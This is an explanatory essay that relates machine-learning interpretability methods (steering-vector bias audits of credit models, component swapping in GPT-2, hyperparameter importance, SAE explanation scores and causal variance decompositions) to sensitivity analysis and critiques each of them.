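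Cyberey and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the models' decisions depend on gender or race. The usual test changes the stated gender in the prompt and compares the answers. Cyberey and colleagues instead changed the activations with a steering vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept. To find the direction for gender, they ran each model on sentences with gendered language and compared its activations between the sentences it associates with women and those it associates with men.

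The audit then proceeds as follows:

1. Leave the applicant's gender out of the prompt.
2. At one layer of the model, remove whatever the activations already contain along the gender direction.
3. Add λ times the steering vector, where λ runs from −1 (male) to 1 (female) in steps of 0.2.
4. Record the prediction for each value of λ, and fit a straight line to the predictions for all applicants.

The invented input is λ, and the slope of the line measures sensitivity. The slope is closer to the mean elementary effect in the Morris method than to a Sobol index, so opposite effects on different applicants can cancel out.

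The table shows results for the predicted probability of bad credit, in percentage points. A negative number means the model rates women as better risks.

| Model | Steering | Stated gender | Strongly gendered names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | −3.66 | +1.10 | −1.84 |

Llama-3.1-8B looked almost neutral when Cyberey and colleagues changed the stated gender, but steering showed a much larger effect. They then checked this with ordinary prompts that gave the applicant a first name but no gender. The gap was 4.26 points for names used almost only by women or almost only by men, and 0.54 points when they included nearly all names. For Fin-Llama3-8B, a model adapted to finance, changing the stated gender showed an effect in the opposite direction from the other two tests.

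The names make the finding more convincing because they show that the effect also occurs with realistic prompts. An auditor without access to the activations could have found the effect by using names, but with steering the auditor doesn't have to guess which words hint at gender.

The sizes in the first column are not directly comparable with the rest because the slope is the change per unit of λ, and going from male to female covers two units. A full switch would therefore change the prediction by about twice the slope. The vector may also include traits other than gender, such as caring or ambition, because the sentences used to build it reflect gender stereotypes.

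Cyberey and colleagues checked for such side effects by recalculating the first-order indices of the other attributes. In the credit test, steering changed none of the largest indices by more than 0.01, while adding names changed some of them by up to 0.07. This is weak evidence that steering avoids side effects, because adding the same amount to every prediction would leave all the indices unchanged, whatever else the vector contained.

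The choice of sentences can matter considerably. In a test with invented criminal cases, steering the legal model Saul-7B towards "black" raised its conviction rate by 19.66 points per unit of λ when the vector came from dialect data, and by 4.62 points when it came from texts about racial identity. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the two vectors came from different layers and had different scales.

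### Swapping and zeroing components

The inputs can also be parts of the network. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers, each with an attention block, which brings in information from earlier words, and an MLP block, which processes each word's position separately. Each of the 24 blocks adds a vector to a running total, which the model uses to predict the next word. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) treats each block's vector at the last word of the prompt as an input.

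Their main task is recalling facts, with prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by". The output Y is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its score for a wrong one. They intervene on each block in two ways:

- Swapping replaces the block's vector with the one that the same block produces for another prompt, called the donor. The donor is one of the ten prompts most similar in Y and in how much each layer contributes to the answer.
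- Zeroing replaces the block's vector with zeros, which removes its contribution.

The score for swapping is

(average of (Y − Y after swapping)²) / (2 × variance of Y)

and the score for zeroing has the same form. This is the squared-difference formula for the total index, and its factor of 2 assumes that the old and new values are independent draws from the same distribution. That fits swapping, where both vectors come from real prompts, but not zeroing, where the new value is always the same.

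Suppose a block's only effect is to add an amount c to the output Y, where c varies between prompts with variance 1 and Y has variance 5. If the donor is unrelated to the original prompt, swapping gives 2 / 10 = 0.2 whatever the average of c. Zeroing gives (1 + the squared average of c) / 10.

| Average of c | Swapping | Zeroing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
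| 4 | 0.2 | 1.7 | −1.5 |

Guo and colleagues use the sign of the difference to classify blocks. They take a positive difference to mean that the block mainly carries content specific to the prompt, so wrong content does more harm than none, and a negative one to mean that it mainly supplies something the model needs for every prompt. But the formula is biased towards positive differences, because a block whose average contribution is zero scores twice as high for swapping as for zeroing.

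The experiment used 500 matched pairs of prompts, so testing both interventions on 24 blocks took 24,000 runs besides the unaltered ones. The MLP block in the first layer ranked 1st by swapping, with a score of 0.181 compared with 0.044 for the next block, but 9th by zeroing, 11th by its direct contribution to the answer's score and 13th by a gradient-based method. Its swapping score was 2.31 times its zeroing score of 0.078, a difference of 0.103. In the linear example this ratio can't exceed 2, so nonlinear effects or sampling error must also contribute.

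Much of the gap between 1st and 9th place may come from squaring the changes in Y. The zeroing rank probably uses the average drop in Y, as a later test in the same work does, while the swapping rank uses the average squared change. If zeroing a block raises Y by 2 for half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 for the rest, the average drop is 0 but the average squared change is 4. On the squared scale, the first MLP block's zeroing score of 0.078 is higher than any other block's swapping score. The block also ranked 1st on squared changes when Guo and colleagues replaced each vector with its average over all prompts.

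They present the test with average vectors as further support, because swapping still gave the higher score. In the linear case, however, swapping must score higher, because replacing c with its average always gives exactly half the swapping score.

### What the first block carries

Guo and colleagues then varied what the donor shared with the original prompt. A factual prompt has a subject, such as a person, and a relation, such as "is a citizen of". When both differed, swapping the first MLP block gave a score of 0.214. Keeping the subject the same lowered the score only to 0.172, but keeping the relation the same lowered it to 0.081, so the block seems to carry mostly the relation. The attention block in the tenth layer showed the reverse pattern, and its score fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when the subject stayed the same.

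The first result may simply reflect the last word of the prompt. At that position, the first layer probably works mostly with that word, which often indicates the relation. When the donor for the Yahoo prompt was "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the correct answer fell from 1st to 95th place. Swapping the block may have been much like changing "by" to "in".

The block's role also depends on the task. In sentences where the model must predict which of two people's names comes next, the difference between swapping and zeroing was −0.122 for the first MLP block and +0.446 for the attention block in the tenth layer.

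To test the rankings, Guo and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked blocks and zeroed the others at the last word. With two blocks left, the model chose the right answer over the wrong one in 70.0 percent of cases when blocks were ranked by swapping and 57.4 percent when they were ranked by zeroing, compared with 91.2 percent for the unaltered model. With four blocks, the zeroing ranks did slightly better, and with eight there was almost no difference.

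### Why an estimate above 1 is a warning

A total index is a share of the output's variance, so it can't exceed 1. In a proper Sobol design, replacing one input with an independent draw gives a new output with the same distribution as the old one. The two outputs share all their other inputs, so their correlation is never negative, and their average squared difference is at most twice the variance. The total index is that average divided by twice the variance.

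An estimate above 1 means that at least one of these conditions has failed, unless it is due to sampling error. The swap may have put the network into a state that never occurs with real prompts, making its outputs more extreme than usual. For example, if Y has a variance of 1 and swapping a block always lowers Y by 3, the estimate is 9 / 2 = 4.5, which cannot be read as a share of the variance.

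Guo and colleagues exclude such blocks from interpretation. Across three tasks, the rule excluded 3 of 72 results for GPT-2 small, all from the first layer and none from factual recall. In one of these cases, where the model had to continue a repeated sequence, swapping the first MLP block moved the correct word from 1st to 3,408th place.

The rule detects only gross failures. When Guo and colleagues replaced the first MLP block's vector with random noise, the score was only 0.101, even though noise is hardly a realistic activation. They also apply the rule to zeroing, where a score above 1 doesn't necessarily indicate a problem. In the last row of the table above, for example, the block scores 1.7 only because its average contribution is large.

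A score below 1 also doesn't make the result a true total index. Computing a total index means changing one input while holding the others fixed, but later blocks calculate their vectors from earlier ones, so changing an earlier block changes them too. When Guo and colleagues swapped the first MLP block but held the late layers at their original values, the effect of the swap fell by 82 percent. Most of the first block's score therefore reflects changes in other blocks, which the analysis treats as separate inputs.

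### How large the tested models are

All of these models are small by current standards. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters. The only other model that Guo and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters and 56 blocks. In Qwen, the first attention block had the highest swapping score, and zeroing that block did even more harm. So the first layer was important in both models, but the type of block and its role differed. The language models in the bias audit have 7 to 8 billion parameters. Fel and colleagues used image classifiers and text models that were already standard in 2021. The weld classifier has 11.7 million parameters.

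None of this work shows whether the findings hold for frontier systems in late 2026. Outside researchers usually can't test the activation methods on these systems, because the leading developers keep the weights private. The language model tests also all measure a short answer, often a single word, while current systems may write pages of reasoning or take many actions before reaching a decision. Guo and colleagues propose summing the score differences over all the words of a longer answer but have not tested this on a language model.

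## Is interpreting a model a form of sensitivity analysis?

If pixels, words and attention blocks can all serve as inputs, almost any question about a trained model starts to look like a question for sensitivity analysis. Scholbeck and colleagues defend that conclusion in general. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of a trained model reports how some output responds to some input.
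2. Sensitivity analysis studies how a system's outputs respond to its inputs, whatever the system.
3. Training, tuning and explaining are themselves functions with inputs and outputs, so together they form such a system.
4. Interpretation is therefore sensitivity analysis applied to machine learning.

The first two premises are enough to support the claim for explanations of a finished model. The third is more original and extends the claim to the steps before and after training.

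### The training pipeline as a system

Sensitivity analysts are used to systems of linked models. A climate simulator may couple separate models of the atmosphere, the ocean, the land and the sea ice, which pass their outputs to one another. Scholbeck and colleagues describe machine learning in the same way, with four functions:

| Function | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Training data, hyperparameters | Trained model |
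| Hyperparameter-to-error function | Hyperparameters | Estimated error on new data |
| Tuner | Data, learner, range of hyperparameters to search, measures of loss | Best hyperparameters found |
| Explainer | Trained model, data, the explanation's own settings | Explanation |

A change at one step affects every later step. Changing the number of layers, for example, produces a different network and so a different explanation, even if the explainer uses the same data. Scholbeck and colleagues concede that this may look obvious, but argue that describing such effects formally requires writing down the functions first.

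A method that works for one function may also work for another. Partial dependence can show how a prediction varies with income, or how a model's error varies with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Simulator users also have ways to handle crashed runs without repeating the whole experiment, and these could help people who tune neural networks when training fails.

### Hyperparameters as inputs

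In 2014 Frank Hutter and colleagues applied functional ANOVA to the function that maps hyperparameters to error. Each evaluation takes a full training run, so they fitted a random forest to the results and decomposed the forest, much as engineers analyse a surrogate for a slow simulator. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (2025) describes this as one of the earliest principled methods for analysing how hyperparameters affect error.

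*ExaTune* (2026) covers every combination of hyperparameter values on a grid. It averages the performance at each value of a hyperparameter, then divides the variance of these averages by the total variance. This ratio is the first-order index with all grid combinations treated as equally likely, so two hyperparameters that matter only in combination both get an importance of zero.

*ExaTune* adds a rank correlation and the gap between the best and worst averages, and combines all three rankings to guard against the flaws of any single measure. But the two added measures also evaluate one hyperparameter at a time, so they can miss interactions. *Which Hyperparameters Matter?* (2026) proposes a Shapley-based sensitivity analysis of hyperparameters that accounts for interactions.

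Hyperparameters are choices, like the height of a dyke, so their distribution is the range that someone decided to search. Suppose three learning rates give errors of 90, 10 and 10 percent, and turning on a second option always lowers the error by 4 points. Over the full grid, the learning rate explains 99.7 percent of the variance. If the search excludes the learning rate that gives 90 percent error, the second option explains all of the variance.

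Some newer measures therefore focus on configurations that perform well. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) compares three importance measures on networks that learn tasks from the video game Doom. For one design choice, functional ANOVA gave an importance of 0.33, while PED-ANOVA, which focused on the best tenth of the configurations, gave 0.16. The paper concludes that different measures pick out "entirely distinct" hyperparameters. That seems too strong, since both measures assigned this design choice some importance, but a hyperparameter that can ruin training may not be one that improves a good model.

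Some hyperparameters exist only when another takes a certain value. For example, there is no number of layers to set if the tuner has chosen a random forest. Sobol indices assume a fixed list of inputs, so such cases need an adapted method. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) develops one for hierarchical search spaces. Partial dependence shows whether to raise or lower a setting, which variance shares don't, and Julia Moosbauer and colleagues applied it to tuning in 2021.

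### The settings of an explanation as inputs

Explanations have their own settings, such as the set of cases over which partial dependence averages, and Scholbeck and colleagues suggest varying these too. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for descriptions that one language model had written of another's internal workings.

The descriptions concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs), extra networks that re-express a language model's activations as a long list of components, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers call these components "features", but here that term could be confused with a model's inputs. A language model called the explainer reads passages that activate a component and describes what they have in common. Another, called the scorer, uses the description to predict where the component is active in other text.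 Researchers use the resulting scores to compare SAE designs.

The experiment varied four settings, namely the collection of text (corpus), the random draw of passages, the explainer, and the wording of the description. It also varied the SAE design, which is what such scores should reveal. There were four kinds of score:

- Simulation is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.
- Detection tests whether the scorer can tell activating passages from others.
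- Fuzzing does the same for marked words within a passage.
- Purity measures whether strong activations are confined to the described concept.

The table gives shares of variance in percent, first for the language model Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
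| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The SAE design accounts for 15 percent in one case and 3 percent or less in all the others. A researcher who compares two designs using one corpus and one draw could therefore easily mistake a chance difference for a better design. The main text gives somewhat different shares, such as 59 rather than 50 percent for the draw in simulation scores on Pythia, but the pattern is the same.

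The shares in each row add up to about 100 percent, so they evidently leave out the statistical model's term for lasting differences between components and divide up only the variation due to the settings and the SAE design. A separate statistic, the intraclass correlation, measures the share of variance due to those differences. In sensitivity analysis, this is a first-order index with the component as the input. For simulation scores on Pythia, it was 0.86 when only the wording changed but −0.02, effectively zero, when only the draw changed, so a component's score on one draw did not predict its score on the next. Five draws for one component led to almost identical descriptions, but its scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

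The average simulation score over about 240 Pythia components was −0.12 in one draw and 0.52 in another. If the passages for each component had varied independently, these averages should have differed by only a few hundredths. Something must have shifted most of the scores together, so part of the large share attributed to the draw may be specific to this experiment.

The small share for SAE design is also ambiguous, because the scores may be too noisy to show real differences, or the three designs may be about equally easy to interpret. The experiment used a single scorer and one layer of each language model, and van der Ben and colleagues do not claim that the result holds beyond that setup. Repeating the scoring with several random draws takes little compute, and their main advice is to do this before comparing designs.

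### Explanations that do not measure influence

The first premise, that an explanation describes how outputs respond to inputs, fits some explanations only loosely. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a case that would alter the prediction. Suppose a bank approves applicants whose score, 2x1 + x2, is at least 10. An applicant with x1 = x2 = 3 scores 9. If we measure a change by adding the absolute changes in both features, the smallest change that leads to approval raises x1 to 3.5 and leaves x2 at 3. The explanation therefore omits x2, although x2 affects every applicant's score.

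Scholbeck and colleagues count counterfactuals among the outputs of the explainer. This is defensible, because the search for a counterfactual relies on how the prediction responds to the features. The most similar method in sensitivity analysis is factor mapping, which also works back from a desired output to the inputs. But a counterfactual isn't an index of a feature's influence, and a set of counterfactuals doesn't rank the features.

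Only some explanations by example measure how an output responds to a change in an input, as sensitivity analysis does. One such explanation estimates how the prediction for a loan applicant would change if one past loan were missing from the training data, which are an input to the learner. Showing the applicant the three most similar past loans doesn't measure any response.

Explaining how a network computes its output is harder to treat as sensitivity analysis. Suppose one program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and another calculates n(n + 1)/2. They work differently but return the same result for every n, so no sensitivity analysis of n can distinguish them. Swapping activations inside a network can reveal some differences of this kind, because the internal components then become the inputs to the analysis. But an analyst who finds that a component matters still has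 to work out what it does.

Scholbeck and colleagues include explanations specific to neural networks, such as saliency maps and studies that remove parts of a network. They don't claim to cover every possible interpretation, and they argue that a common framework is useful even if it has exceptions.

### How much a broad definition explains

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, describe many of the same methods differently, as statistics of a function. They define such a statistic as anything that turns a function, a distribution and a case into one or more numbers. This includes SHAP values, derivatives and counterfactuals, as well as error rates and measures of fairness. On this view, explaining models is applied statistics, with learned functions in place of data sets.

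A method can belong under both headings, which suggests that belonging under either doesn't mean much. Bordt and colleagues accept that a method can meet their definition without being useful to anyone. To explain something, it also needs a clear link to an intuitive question. Counterfactuals have this link because they show what would have to change to get a different prediction. Most methods that score features lack it, in their view. These methods are all meant to find the important features, but their results differ so much that they can't all be measuring the same kind of importance.

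Two kinds of argument can support the claim that a formula captures an intuitive idea. One is that several independent attempts to define the idea turn out to be equivalent, as happened with computability in the 1930s. The other is that only one formula satisfies a list of desired properties. The total index has some support of the first kind, because formulas based on variance, retraining and conditional permutation agree on it for squared loss. Shapley values rely on the second kind, which is weakened by the fact that Verdinelli and Wasserman started from different properties and arrived at a different measure.

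Settings in sensitivity analysis, such as factor fixing, require an analyst to decide what "important" means before choosing an index. Scholbeck and colleagues complain that in machine learning the method often determines the meaning. This seems a better reason to borrow from sensitivity analysis than the claim that interpretation is a branch of it.

*Bridging Gaps in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Scholbeck, 2024) is a thesis that includes the position paper. In it, Scholbeck concedes that the paper lacks a complete mathematical framework and regrets that it set aside unsupervised learning, where the data have no target to predict. Another chapter partly fills the gap on unsupervised learning with a method suggested by the paper's broad view of interpretation as sensitivity analysis. The method shuffles a feature and records which cases move to a different cluster, much like permutation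 importance with the cluster label as the output.

### Inputs that are already known

The settings don't carry over to trained models unchanged. Factor prioritisation assumes that the inputs are uncertain, but a bank already knows an applicant's income when it runs its model. The first-order index of income therefore describes variation between applicants rather than uncertainty about any one applicant's income. If the index is 0.4, the variance of the predictions among applicants with the same income is, on average, 60 percent of the variance among all applicants.

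A feature that never varies has a variance-based sensitivity index of zero, however much the model relies on it. Suppose a bank uses an international credit model in a single country. The applicant's country explains none of the variance in the model's output across the bank's applicants, even if the model would reject the same people if they lived abroad.

Factor prioritisation has its original meaning again when a feature's value is still unknown. For example, a doctor choosing one test for a new patient may want to know which result would most reduce the uncertainty about the model's prediction. This fits the classical definition if the doctor uses the distribution of results for similar patients.

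Scholbeck and colleagues use a broader definition of sensitivity analysis that doesn't mention uncertainty, so the objection doesn't rule out calling interpretation sensitivity analysis under their definition. But the usual wording of a result, such as "income explains 40 percent of the uncertainty", is still incorrect for a trained model.

### The model, the learner and the world

An index can describe a fitted model, the learning procedure that produced it, or the part of the world the data came from. Suppose y = x1 + noise, where x1 and x2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and x2 has no effect of its own. A training algorithm that keeps only one feature happens to pick x2 and fits the model 0.9x2. If x2 were unavailable, the algorithm would fit the model x1 instead.

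| Object | Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | Share of the predictions' variance (marginal replacement) | 0 | 1 |
| Learning procedure | Rise in squared loss after retraining without the feature | 0 | −0.19 |
| World | Total effect in the best possible prediction | 0.19 | 0 |

The model therefore depends entirely on x2, even though x2 adds no information about y beyond what x1 provides and the developer would do better to remove it.

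Reyero Lobo and colleagues want to understand the process that generated the data. They treat a trained model as a surrogate for that process, much as engineers use a surrogate model in place of a simulator. They argue that an analyst should first define importance for the process, then estimate it with whatever models work best, and finally provide statistical guarantees. On this view, the reliance on x2 would be an estimation error. Equally accurate models can have very different explanations, so they recommend taking several fitted models into account. They cite recent evidence that averaging the models' predictions before calculating importance generally works better than averaging the importance scores.

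They acknowledge that this approach depends on the quality of the model. A model that predicts badly gives little insight into the world. Someone who studies the model for its own sake doesn't need it to predict well.

The two views disagree most clearly when two equally accurate models have different explanations. A geneticist who wants to know which genes affect a disease has to conclude that at least one explanation is misleading. An auditor can accept both explanations, because each correctly describes a different model.

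The model is the more natural object for sensitivity analysis, though neither view is right for every purpose. The indices for the flood example describe an equation, and they describe the river only as far as the equation is correct. Scholbeck and colleagues, however, question the value of explaining a model that reflects no real phenomenon, and suggest computing derivatives or elementary effects only where the training data are dense.

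### Why variance explained is not causation

Changing a feature changes a model's prediction, because the prediction is calculated from the feature, but it may not change the real outcome. For example, an applicant who pays off a debt to improve their score in a credit model may get the loan without becoming any more likely to repay it. Scholbeck and colleagues reply that answering causal questions takes further assumptions, such as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. They leave causality out of their framework because, they argue, it matters only in some applications, whereas predictions always matter.

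*Graph-based causal variance decompositions* (Saarela and Karvanen, 2026) works out when a variance share has a causal meaning. Its method adds the inputs one at a time and credits each with the variance it explains beyond what the earlier inputs explain. The result depends on the order. For y = x1 + x2, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, x1 gets 3.24 and x2 gets 0.36 if x1 is added first, and the amounts are reversed if x2 is added first.

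Both results are arithmetically correct, but their causal meaning depends on why the inputs are correlated. If x1 causes x2, raising x1 by 1 also raises x2 by 0.8 on average, so y rises by 1.8. The figure of 3.24 (1.8²) is then the variance that x1 causes. If a hidden third quantity causes both inputs, raising x1 by 1 leaves x2 unchanged, so y rises by only 1. The data and a perfect predictive model would look the same in both cases, so no index calculated from them can show which case holds.

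Saarela and Karvanen begin with a causal graph and add the inputs in order, causes before effects. An input's share is causal if the inputs before it account for every non-causal link between that input and the outcome. In their main example, the outcome is whether a hospital patient receives timely care. The patient's social group affects their clinical condition, which hospital they go to and the care they receive. Their condition also affects which hospital they go to and their care, and the hospital affects their care.

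Suppose an unrecorded factor affects both the patient's condition and their care. The share for condition then has no causal meaning, because it includes some of that factor's influence, but the shares for social group and hospital are still causal. An analyst can use the graph to check separately whether each share is causal.

An analyst may also depart from the causal order on purpose. If clinical condition comes before social group, the share of variance attributed to group describes differences in care among patients with the same condition. In simulations that used the causal order, group accounted for almost none of the variance because its effects through different paths cancelled out. When condition came first, group accounted for 7 to 8 percent. That share can be read causally only if no hidden factor affects both condition and care.

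The estimates can be poor even when the graph is correct. In the same simulations, Saarela and Karvanen tuned gradient-boosted trees to predict the outcome well, but the estimated shares were still biased, and the trees tended to leave too much variance unexplained. Increasing the sample from 500 to 1,500 patients removed only part of the bias. A logistic regression that included all the right terms had much less bias, but with real data nobody knows in advance which terms are right.
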